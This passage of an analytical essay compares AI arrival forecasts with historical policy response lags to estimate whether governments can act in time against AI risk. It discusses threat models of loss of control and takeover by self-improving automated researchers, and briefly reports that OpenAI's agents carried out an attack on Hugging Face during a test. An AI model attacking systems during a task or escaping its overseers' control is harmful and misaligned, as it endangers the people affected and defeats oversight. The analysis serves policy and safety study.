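Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts could differ this much even if they disagreed only about how likely automated AI research is to set off a large enough acceleration. Suppose both saw a 75% chance (an invented figure) that companies would fully automate AI research in time. If automation then had a 70% chance of setting off that acceleration, the total would be about 53%, which matches Kokotajlo's forecast. If it had a 25% chance, the total would be about 19%, which matches Erdil's. The example in the earlier table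 shows why informed people can disagree about this chance. It depends on how much extra research each doubling needs and how much more a better AI can do with the same chips, and nobody has good public measurements of either.

Kokotajlo thinks AI better than any expert will more likely than not exist before 2029, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Part of this gap comes from the different milestones. Most of the rest comes from how strong each expects the feedback loop to be. If it is weak, progress depends on chips, factories and data, which take years to accumulate.

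The next year will test Kokotajlo's forecast more than Erdil's. If 2027 ends without automated AI research, Kokotajlo's forecast will have been wrong and Erdil's doubts will look stronger, but that would not show that 2040 is right. Erdil also predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right about the robots, machines will have made a good start on the kind of work that is hard for them according to Moravec's paradox.

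### The record since 2025

Forecasters who expect slow progress have lately done worse than those who expect fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who expected whatever these leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

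The misses were often large. Todd was more optimistic than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but he expected AI to solve only 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. AI had already solved 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario Todd considers especially aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

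The panel's own forecasts also went out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Erdil's record is mixed in the same way. In Epoch AI's conversation *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he says he was too pessimistic about mathematics, because he had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also thought the leading companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. Anthropic alone was within that range by September.

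But several of these errors have the same cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd says that many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. The faster pace continued, so forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. These errors are closer to one surprise than to five independent ones. A forecaster could have misjudged the pace and still be right about 2045.

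Most of the measures also concern things that computers can check or that companies can sell. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Eighteen months is long enough to show who judged the current pace best, but not how far away the milestone is or whether progress will slow before reaching it. Todd's rule, which stretches company leaders' timelines by up to three times, has the same limit. In 2025 Erdil cited the view of Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, that AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything in two to three years. Applying the rule gives two to nine years, or 2027 to 2034, but nobody knows whether a rule that worked for promises about six months also works for this one.

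Mathematics is one of the few areas where a forecast for decades ahead can already be tested. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of those problems. Todd thinks the claim is probably right, although full validation could take years. If it holds up, AI reached the milestone 28 years earlier than forecast, and less than two years after the researchers made the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

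The 2054 answer also casts doubt on the survey's main date. Researchers expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2042, yet expected one especially hard task to take until 2054. Like the answers about occupations, this suggests that many respondents did not check whether their dates were consistent.

### How far the dates have moved

The date for machines that beat people at every task has moved forward in every round of AI Impacts' survey since the first.

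| Year of answers | Respondents | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, around when ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the change at thirteen years, using 2060 as the 2022 forecast. Some of the change may reflect who answered, since AI Impacts invited researchers from six conferences and journals in 2023 and from only two the year before.

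Following the same people over time helps separate changes of mind from changes in the sample. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in April 2025, Erdil (2025) expected remote work to be fully automated in about twenty years, or around 2045. In an interview with Patel that year, the headline figure for AGI was three decades. Erdil now expects full automation in 2040. Since full automation should take at least as long as automating remote work, his forecast has moved at least five years earlier in nineteen months.

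The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the same people's answers over nine months, though on a different question. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Most people's general view of AI therefore changed little, even though developments that year exceeded many of their specific predictions.

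Forecasts have also moved later. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar reasoning about computing power to predict the late 2020s, which could still prove right. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

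Between 2016 and 2024, the survey's forecast date moved 19 years earlier, or about 2.4 years for every year that passed. If that continued, the forecast date would match the current year in about 2030. That projection is unreliable because it rests on four surveys and one large jump, and Moravec's example shows that the direction can reverse. Still, researchers who noticed the drift should have moved their dates further than they did, because anyone who expects to hold an earlier date next year already has a reason to hold it now.

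These revisions are as large as the response times that planners would have to allow for. Thirteen years passed between the warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and the survey's date moved by about as much between 2022 and 2023 alone. In 2022, a government that wanted to finish an equally slow response by the date in the latest survey could have planned to start in 2046. A year later it would have had to start in 2034, and after the 2024 round, in 2029. The forecast revisions alone would have removed seventeen years of planned waiting in about two years.

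## Is the forecast date the deadline for action?

A forecast gives the year when AI will probably be able to do something. The last year when people can still prevent harm may be earlier or later, depending on the milestone the forecaster chose and the danger in question. A single company could lose control of an AI system, whereas mass unemployment would require thousands of companies to adopt AI.

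### The order of events

The forecasts concern events that would probably happen in roughly this order:

1. AI can do all of a company's AI research (the superhuman AI researcher, or SAR).
2. AI is better than top experts at virtually all mental work (TED-AI).
3. Machines can do nearly every job, including physical ones.
4. Companies use AI so widely that it transforms the economy.

The last two could overlap, since automating half of all jobs would already have large economic effects.

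The AI Futures Project estimated the early gaps in December 2025, counting from a slightly earlier event, AI that can replace a company's programmers. Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three. His model's figures were 26% and 43%. He raised the second mostly because the model leaves out how AI could help design and make chips. In the simulations, getting from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence sometimes takes only months, and sometimes the feedback loop stalls until companies get more chips.

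In November 2026, the group forecast SAR in 2027 and a roughly even chance of TED-AI before 2028, which implies a shorter gap. This pace is close to that of the group's original scenario, in which AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

Estimates of the later gaps are much less useful. The 56-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations in AI Impacts' latest survey probably reflects the wording of the questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect large economic effects to come decades after the technology exists.

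The point of no return has no fixed place in this order. The blogger thezvi defines it as the time when, for practical purposes, human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He distinguishes this point from a takeover in which AI is visibly in charge, and he expects people to lose their influence gradually. People could therefore pass the point without noticing.

Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that such statements are confusing, because some people mean extinction and others mean a milder, gradual loss of influence. Paul Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*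 (2026), which quotes him, calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier. Most people who fear extreme risks from AI think the danger is a few years away. These are personal judgements that can't be checked against any past case.

### The case for an early deadline

Lifland and colleagues think the dangerous step is using an automated researcher to build its own successors. They think companies are not on track to make such a system pursue the goals people intend. If its goals are wrong, the systems it builds may be worse, and people will understand less and less of the work. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's report, Luisa Rodriguez says each new model arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to check it before it helps build the next. According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra of METR expects the systems at the end of this process to be able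 to overpower humanity very easily.

On this view, the catastrophe might come a year or more after SAR, but the last good opportunity to prevent it comes before a company hands its research over to AI. Lifland and colleagues also argue for acting early because they think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If it did, rules that bind the original company would not be enough.

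More generally, events may move much faster after the forecast date, leaving less time for decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would have happened if the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had all come within ten years. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

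When technology advances ten times as fast, people don't think ten times as fast and parliaments keep to their usual calendars, so the result isn't just the same history happening faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

At a rate of a century of research per decade, ten years of research takes one year. Suppose an automated researcher arrives in year 0, and a dangerous technology is ten years of ordinary research away. Suppose also that governments need four years to respond: one to investigate, two to pass a law and one to train inspectors. The table shows what happens if they begin in year 0.

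| Pace of research after year 0 | Technology arrives | Response works from | Result | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Year 10 | Year 4 | 6 years to spare | Year 6 |
| Twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 4 | 1 year to spare | Year 1 |
| Ten times as fast | Year 1 | Year 4 | 3 years late | 3 years before year 0 |

At ten times the ordinary pace, the officials have only just finished investigating when the technology arrives. To be ready, they would have had to start three years before the automated researcher existed, when the danger was still hypothetical. Doubling the pace is much less damaging in this example. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far too small a speedup to support this argument. The estimate also covers only AI research, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about technology in general.

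"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that technological progress will more likely than not speed up tenfold once AI can match the world's researchers. It calculates that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over ten years, or roughly double every year. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold. That leaves a great deal of room for error, but the calculation counts mainly thinking, and the paper acknowledges that research also needs equipment, physical labour and experiments that take time, such as drug trials.

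They answer that fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere. That may be true on average, but lead time depends on which technology does the harm. Software for breaking into computers could improve very quickly. A new biological weapon would probably still require laboratory work, so its deadline might come later than the average suggests.

### The case for a late deadline

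Narayanan and Kapoor divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most advances in generative AI so far count as invention.

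They also think the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from using it rather than developing it. If so, the timing of most dangers would depend on when AI is used rather than on when an automated researcher is built. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they expect the transformative effects to unfold over decades, which would give societies time to notice and correct problems.

One of their examples compares chess with driving. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned within a few hours to beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of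 cases when hospitals used it.

Radiology shows how little a new AI capability may change employment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect.

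### Who has to adopt AI?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. In one study, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may take years to approve an official tool. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

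These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they can overstate how much people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could take a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session. That's true of some decisions, but it doesn't show that the whole economy will change quickly.

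The project also rejects the idea that learning has a fixed speed limit. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns. This is a good objection to generalizing from cars. But even if an AI system learned to drive in a week, regulators would still need evidence that it drives safely, and collecting that evidence takes time.

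The stronger part of the reply is that the users who matter in the project's scenarios are mainly the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for customers or regulators. The slow progress on real research tasks that Naam describes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is a reason to expect SAR later, but it doesn't show that there will be a long delay between SAR and its use.

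The attack on Hugging Face also counts against the claim that risk comes mainly from deployment. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, before any customer had adopted them for that kind of work, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not have prevented it. The damage was limited, however, and a much larger disaster might still require AI to have wide access to factories, weapons or infrastructure.

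Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that job losses and other economy-wide effects will lag well behind AI capabilities. Their argument is much less reassuring about losing control of AI, because that could begin in the organisations that adopt it first.

### What has to be ready by then?

A response can meet the deadline in three senses. By that date, governments may have agreed on measures, the measures may be in force, or they may already be reducing the danger. These stages can be years apart. Damage to the ozone layer, for example, continued long after governments agreed to the 1987 treaty.

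An agreement to limit CFCs was still very useful in 1987, because ozone loss built up gradually and each tonne kept out of the air reduced the eventual harm. If harm from AI also built up gradually, as some harms to workers may, measures agreed by the deadline and tightened later could be enough. But a treaty that takes effect a year after an irreversible loss of control would be useless, so measures against that danger have to be working by the deadline.

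Anthropic's safety policy illustrates the difficulty. Rodriguez explains that it sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 it said it had not reached the threshold. In a comment thezvi quotes, Cotra thought it looked as though the company already had, based on METR's report. Cotra's view is debatable, because METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

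But the faster progress began in October 2025, and METR's report came thirteen months later. If progress had been ten times as fast, those thirteen months would have contained more than ten years of ordinary progress. Measures that begin only when outsiders confirm a milestone may therefore start too late, even if everyone agreed on them in advance.

### How to move an arrival date

For loss of control, the safest deadline is the year an automated researcher arrives. Forecasts of later milestones have to be moved earlier to estimate that year. The adjustments below are rough and use whole calendar years.

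| What the forecast dates | Deadline for loss of control |
|---|---|
| Automated researcher | The same year |
| AI better than experts at mental work | 1 year earlier |
| AGI, machines better at every task, or full automation | 3 years earlier |

The one-year adjustment follows the AI Futures Project's view that TED-AI could come within months of SAR. The three-year adjustment is a judgement based on Lifland's estimate of a 60% chance that AI would go from automating programming to superintelligence in less than three years. If the feedback loop is weak, the gap could be much longer. But an automated researcher would then be less dangerous, because people would still have time to act after it arrived.

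The same deadlines can also apply to AI that helps people kill on a large scale, but this danger could come sooner because a system would need expert knowledge of only one field, such as biology, and would not need to be capable of AI research.

For harms that depend on widespread use, the arrival date should instead move later, by a cautious ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would justify twenty or more, but the rapid uptake among doctors and lawyers is a reason not to count on such a long delay. With these adjustments, AI Impacts' date of 2042 for machines better than humans at every task becomes 2039 for loss of control and 2052 for harms that require most of the economy to adopt AI.

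The response lag should include the time between agreeing on a measure and making it work. Moving the arrival date earlier to allow for that time as well would count the same years twice. For ozone, the lag is 13 years if it ends with an agreement, and 22 if it ends when industrialised countries had stopped making the ozone-depleting chemicals.

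## Do the windows reach thirteen to thirty years, and how much depends on the forecast?

Most of the plausible windows for AI risk reach thirteen years, but few reach thirty. Each window in the table below runs from one of five candidate warning dates to one of four forecast dates. The forecasts concern different milestones: 2027 for an automated AI researcher, 2032 for the first general AI system (Metaculus users), 2040 for full automation (Ege Erdil), and 2050 for AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, if AGI comes before 2100. Windows are marked "below", "within" or "above" the usual range of past response lags. The last column gives the dates thirteen and thirty years after each warning date.

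| Warning | AI arrives 2027 | 2032 | 2040 | 2050 | Response with past lags finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67, above | 72, above | 80, above | 90, above | 1973–1990 |
| 2008 | 19, within | 24, within | 32, above | 42, above | 2021–2038 |
| 2014 | 13, within | 18, within | 26, within | 36, above | 2027–2044 |
| 2023 | 4, below | 9, below | 17, within | 27, within | 2036–2053 |
| 2026 | 1, below | 6, below | 14, within | 24, within | 2039–2056 |

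Of the sixteen windows outside the 1960 row, twelve are at least thirteen years long and only three are longer than thirty. The 1960 row is misleadingly reassuring, as explained below.

A window within the thirteen-to-thirty-year range would have been long enough for some past responses and too short for others. The window from 2014 to 2027 falls within the range only because the ozone response took exactly thirteen years. At the pace of the responses to acid rain and leaded petrol, effective action would come nine and seventeen years too late, respectively. If the warning came in 2023, even a response as quick as the ozone one would finish in 2036, four years too late for the 2032 forecast.

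### From windows to probabilities

Since so many windows fall within the range, it helps to estimate how likely a response is to fit into each one. The simplest assumption is that every lag from 13 to 30 years is equally likely. The chance that a response fits into a window of w years is then

(w − 13) / 17

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. The 17 is the distance from 13 to 30. A window of 26 years covers 13 of those 17 years, so the chance is 76%.

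| Warning | 2027 | 2032 | 2040 | 2050 | Average of 2027, 2040 and 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, before allowing for time used | 35% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 2014 | 0% | 29% | 76% | 100% | 59% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 82% | 35% |
| 2026 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 65% | 24% |

The zero for 2014 and 2027 is slightly too low, because a response exactly as fast as the ozone treaty, at 13 years, would arrive just in time. If each of the eighteen whole-year lags from 13 to 30 were equally likely, the chance would be one in eighteen, or about 6%.

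The even spread of lags and the equal weights in the last column are assumptions. The outcomes behind the averages also differ widely. For a 2014 warning, 59% is the average of no chance, a good chance and certainty. Treating it as slightly better than even odds in every case would greatly overestimate the chance for 2027 and underestimate it for 2050.

The formula counts a response that comes one year late as a complete failure, which is too harsh for harms that build up gradually. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025), a review, cites an estimate that every five years of delay in cutting mercury emissions makes the policy 14% less effective. If some harms from AI behave like that, a late response would still help, and the percentages understate its value.

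### Different weights for the forecasts

There are good reasons to give 2027 more than a third of the weight. Lifland and colleagues all think an automated researcher will probably arrive that year, and people who expected fast progress have recently predicted more accurately than those who expected slow progress. According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in the aggressive scenario *AI 2027*, making it one of the more accurate forecasts. With half the weight on 2027 and a quarter each on 2040 and 2050, the average falls from 59% to 44% for a 2014 warning and from 35% to 26% for a 2023 warning.

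A forecaster who puts most weight on later dates would get higher figures. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The next table uses this whole forecast instead of only its median. It divides the forecast into four equally likely periods, the first beginning in 2027, and assumes that arrival dates are spread evenly within each.

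| Arrival | Share of the forecast | Chance of being in time, 2014 warning | 2023 warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 25% | 35% | 2% |
| 2039–2050 | 25% | 93% | 50% |
| 2050–2065 | 25% | 100% | 98% |
| After 2065 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 82% | 63% |

The averages are well below the 100% and 82% we get by treating 2050 as certain. Uncertainty around a late median lowers the chance of success because an early arrival can ruin a response, while an arrival long after the response has finished brings no further benefit. If we count the 20% chance that AGI does not come before 2100 as success, the averages rise to 86% and 70%.

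Metaculus users expect earlier dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that early in 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The article is not very reliable, since it gives the wrong year for another survey, but its median is close to the date that Metaculus showed in July. At the historical pace, a response to a 2023 warning cannot finish before 2036, so on these figures it has at most a 50% chance of coming in time. For a 2014 warning the maximum is 62%. Both maximums assume that AGI arrives as late as the figures allow.

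These forecasts are hard to combine into one set of weights because the groups differ in who took part and what they forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. As an example of how divided experts are, it reports that in 2025 a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter saw only a 30% chance. Averaging such answers may produce a view that hardly any of the experts hold.

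The figures also change if the deadline differs from the arrival date. For loss of control, equal weights on the adjusted dates of 2027, 2037 and 2047 give averages of 53% for a 2014 warning and 24% for a 2023 warning. For harms that require most of the economy to adopt AI, moving every date ten years later gives 86% and 63%. A 2027 forecast is therefore much less alarming for someone worried mainly about unemployment.

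### Different lags

An even spread of lags from 13 to 30 years is a convenient assumption, and researchers have no general distribution to replace it. Hocherman and her co-authors reviewed 101 publications and observed that findings about delays often apply only to one kind of environmental problem. They measure the response lag from when harm appears. If scientists predict a danger in advance, this gives a shorter lag than counting from the warning, so figures from the two methods can't simply be pooled.

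Some responses took much longer than thirty years. By the 1930s there was convincing evidence that PCBs, industrial chemicals once common in electrical equipment, could harm workers. Bans came only in the 1970s and 1980s, almost half a century later, according to *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants*. The response to mercury took even longer. According to UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, the first recorded death from methylmercury poisoning was in the 19th century, but concerted worldwide action on products such as batteries and light bulbs came only in recent years.

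Other responses look much quicker. Under REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, an average of seven years passed between the official identification of a substance as very dangerous and its phase-out, according to *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children*. The average rose from about 6.5 years for substances identified in 2008–2010 to 7.7 years for those identified in 2011–2013. These figures exclude the time before the authorities accepted that a substance was dangerous, so seven years is an optimistic minimum for a response that begins with a disputed warning.

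*Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* likewise finds delays of a few years to several decades in four cases of pollution that harmed birds, molluscs and salmon. The delays are measured from the first signs of damage in nature, and in every case the chemicals had done profound harm before anyone recognised their effects.

A range of 7 to 50 years covers lags from the REACH average to the response to PCBs. If every lag in that range is equally likely, the chance that the lag fits into a window of w years is (w − 7) / 43. We can instead use the US lags for the three familiar cases, counted to the first binding limit or to nearly complete control. The table compares these assumptions, again giving equal weight to 2027, 2040 and 2050.

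| Range of lags | Warning | 2027 | 2040 | 2050 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual range, 13–30 years | 2014 | 0% | 76% | 100% | 59% |
| | 2023 | 0% | 24% | 82% | 35% |
| Wider range, 7–50 years | 2014 | 14% | 44% | 67% | 42% |
| | 2023 | 0% | 23% | 47% | 23% |
| First binding US limit, 3–22 years | 2014 | 53% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| | 2023 | 5% | 74% | 100% | 60% |
| Nearly complete US control, 22–32 years | 2014 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 47% |
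| | 2023 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% |

These figures do not yet account for the time already used. The wider range slightly improves the odds for 2027, because it includes some very fast responses, but worsens them for the later dates. Treating ozone, acid rain, leaded petrol, asbestos and climate change as five equally likely outcomes gives nearly the same averages as the wider range, 40% and 20%.

The largest difference is between achieving a first binding limit and achieving nearly complete control. After a 2023 warning, a first limit would probably come before 2040, but nearly complete control would come too late at any of the past speeds. With the earlier deadlines for loss of control, the average for nearly complete control is 37% after a 2014 warning and 7% after a 2023 warning. An optimist can reasonably object that nearly complete control is too high a standard, because a few well-chosen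 limits on the most dangerous systems might remove most of the risk.

### Allowing for the years already used

The 2008 row in the table of probabilities needs correcting. It gives a 35% chance of a response in time for 2027, but much of that chance comes from lags of 13 to 18 years. Eighteen years have already passed since the 2008 warning, so if no effective action has followed it, the lag must be longer than 18 years.

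Only the lags from 18 to 30 years remain possible, a span of twelve years. The window to 2027 is 19 years long, so it covers one of those twelve, and the chance is 8%. In general, if u years have passed without effective action and u is between 13 and 30, the chance of fitting into a window of w years is

(w − u) / (30 − u)

as long as w is no more than 30. For a longer window the chance is 100%. The correction lowers the chance for 2032 from 65% to 50% and leaves 2040 and 2050 at 100%, so the average for a 2008 warning falls from 78% to 69%.

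Knowing that no response has come yet doesn't change the 2014 or 2023 rows while the shortest possible lag is 13 years, because only 12 and 3 years have passed. With other lag ranges, it can change the chances a great deal. For a 2014 warning, the chance of a response by 2027 under the wider range falls from 14% to 3%. The chance of a first binding limit falls from 53% to 10%, if nothing that counts as one exists yet.

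The corrected figures for 2008 are still suspiciously favourable for later dates because they rest on the assumption that no lag can exceed 30 years. On that assumption, effective action must come by 2038, however little has happened so far. But four of the five historical lags were longer than 18 years, and only two of those four were short enough for a response that began in 2008 to finish by 2040. Judged by those four cases, the chance of effective action by 2040 is 50%, not 100%. A long delay may mean that action is overdue, but it may also mean that the response is one of the slow ones.

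This problem is most extreme for the 1960 warning. Sixty-six years have passed since Norbert Wiener's article, more than twice the longest lag in the range, so the formula no longer gives an answer. Either the warning was not credible in the sense the usual range requires, or the range is too narrow.

### Matching the warning to the lag

The usual lags start from warnings that led to action, so Wiener's 1960 article is better compared with early warnings that had little effect. The United States took 70 years to respond to the 1925 warnings about leaded petrol. The same lag after 1960 would end in 2030, too late for the 2027 forecast but in time for the others. The 100-year lag for asbestos would end in 2060, too late for all of them. The 67 to 90 years in the 1960 row are therefore no reason for confidence, because past responses to such early warnings were also slower.

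The same doubt applies, less strongly, to 2008. If 2008 is more like 1925 than 1965 in the history of leaded petrol, the usual range is too short for it, and even the corrected percentages are too high.

For 2026, the opposite mistake is possible. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of an article by the news agency of that name, suggests that the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents may have made the public aware of fears of an AI catastrophe. For most of the previous two years, people with those fears had seemed to be losing the argument. If these incidents are AI's counterpart to the ozone hole, the comparable lag is the two years between the hole's discovery and the Montreal Protocol.

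A two-year response starting in 2026 would finish in 2028, a year too late for the 2027 forecast but well before 2032. The table of windows gives a very different result because it applies lags of 13 to 30 years to a late kind of warning. But the ozone treaty came quickly after 1985 partly because countries had already spent years on research and negotiation. Without similar preparation, a two-year lag would be unrealistic for AI.

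These mismatches leave 2014 and 2023 as the most useful dates for the comparison.

### Which date matters most?

The table changes one input at a time to show how much each matters. The baseline is an arrival in 2040 with the usual lags and a warning in 2014 or 2023. The warning date ranges from 2008 to 2023, and the lag rows compare the first US limits with nearly complete US control.

| What changes | 2014 warning (76% at the start) | 2023 warning (24% at the start) |
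|---|---|---|
| Forecast, from 2027 to 2050 | 0–100% | 0–82% |
| Warning date, from 2008 to 2023 | 24–100% | 24–100% |
| Range of lags | 40–100% | 0–74% |

The forecast has the largest effect in both columns, though only by a small margin after a 2023 warning. The time to spare is the arrival date minus the warning date minus the lag, so moving the arrival date one year later, moving the warning one year earlier or shortening every lag by a year each adds about six percentage points to the chance, unless it has already reached 0 or 100%. The forecast has more influence because the plausible arrival dates differ by 23 years, compared with 15 years for the main warning dates and 17 for the usual lags.

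A standard way to compare the effects of the forecast, the warning date and the lag is by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Variances can be added when the influences are independent. If 2027, 2040 and 2050 are equally likely arrival dates, 2008, 2014 and 2023 are equally likely warning dates, and the lag is anywhere from 13 to 30 years, the forecast accounts for 59% of the variance in the time to spare, the warning date for 25% and the lag for 16%. On average the response finishes two and a half years before AI arrives, but the time to spare typically differs from that average by about twelve years.

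That ranking depends on using a narrow range of lags. With lags of 7 to 50 years, the lag accounts for 55% of the variance and the forecast for 32%. People who say the forecast matters most are therefore assuming that past successes are a good guide to how long responses take.

Assigning probabilities to warning dates is also rather artificial, because no future event will settle whether 2014 or 2023 was the first credible warning. We will, however, find out whether an automated researcher arrives in 2027. If none has arrived by the end of 2027, and 2040 and 2050 then get equal weight, the average rises from 59% to 88% for a 2014 warning and from 35% to 53% for a 2023 warning. Better evidence about the arrival date can therefore change the answer considerably within a year or so.

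The chance of a response in time depends heavily on the forecast, even within the AI Impacts surveys. For a warning in 2023, the chance is 65% using that year's survey date of 2047, but 35% using the date of 2042 that Portfolio reports from the next round. It rises to 100% using 2098, that later round's answer about all occupations.

The last table gives the arrival dates at which the answer changes, assuming the usual lags. The 2008 row allows for the time already used.

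| Warning | No chance if AI arrives by | At least even odds from | Certain from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2026 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 2014 | 2027 | 2036 | 2044 |
| 2023 | 2036 | 2045 | 2053 |
| 2026 | 2039 | 2048 | 2056 |

For a 2014 warning, the answer depends on whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2050. Every usual lag is too long for 2027 except ozone's, which fits exactly, and all of them fit before 2050. For a 2023 warning, no usual lag fits if AI arrives in the early 2030s or sooner, and all of them fit if it arrives in the mid-2050s or later. Whether it arrives in 2027 or 2032 makes no difference here, because even 2032 is four years too early for the shortest lag.

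If AI arrives in 2027, the warning date hardly matters, because even a 2008 warning gives only an 8% chance of having enough time at the usual pace. If it arrives in 2050, warnings in 2008 and 2014 leave enough time for every usual lag, and a 2023 warning leaves enough for most.

The warning date matters most for arrivals around 2040. Moving it from 2014 to 2023 lowers the chance of completing the response by 2040 from 76% to 24%, so two people who agree on the forecast and on the history of past responses could still reach opposite conclusions about whether there is enough time. If the warning came in 2014, a response as fast as the one to acid rain would finish in 2036, while one as slow as the response to leaded petrol would finish in 2044.

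## How far has the response to AI risk come by late 2026?

As of early December 2026, the European Union's AI Act is the strongest binding measure against extreme AI risk. It lets regulators demand that a company make a dangerous model safer or withdraw it, but so far they have mainly asked for information. Most other measures are voluntary or only require companies to disclose what they are doing.

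### The European Union

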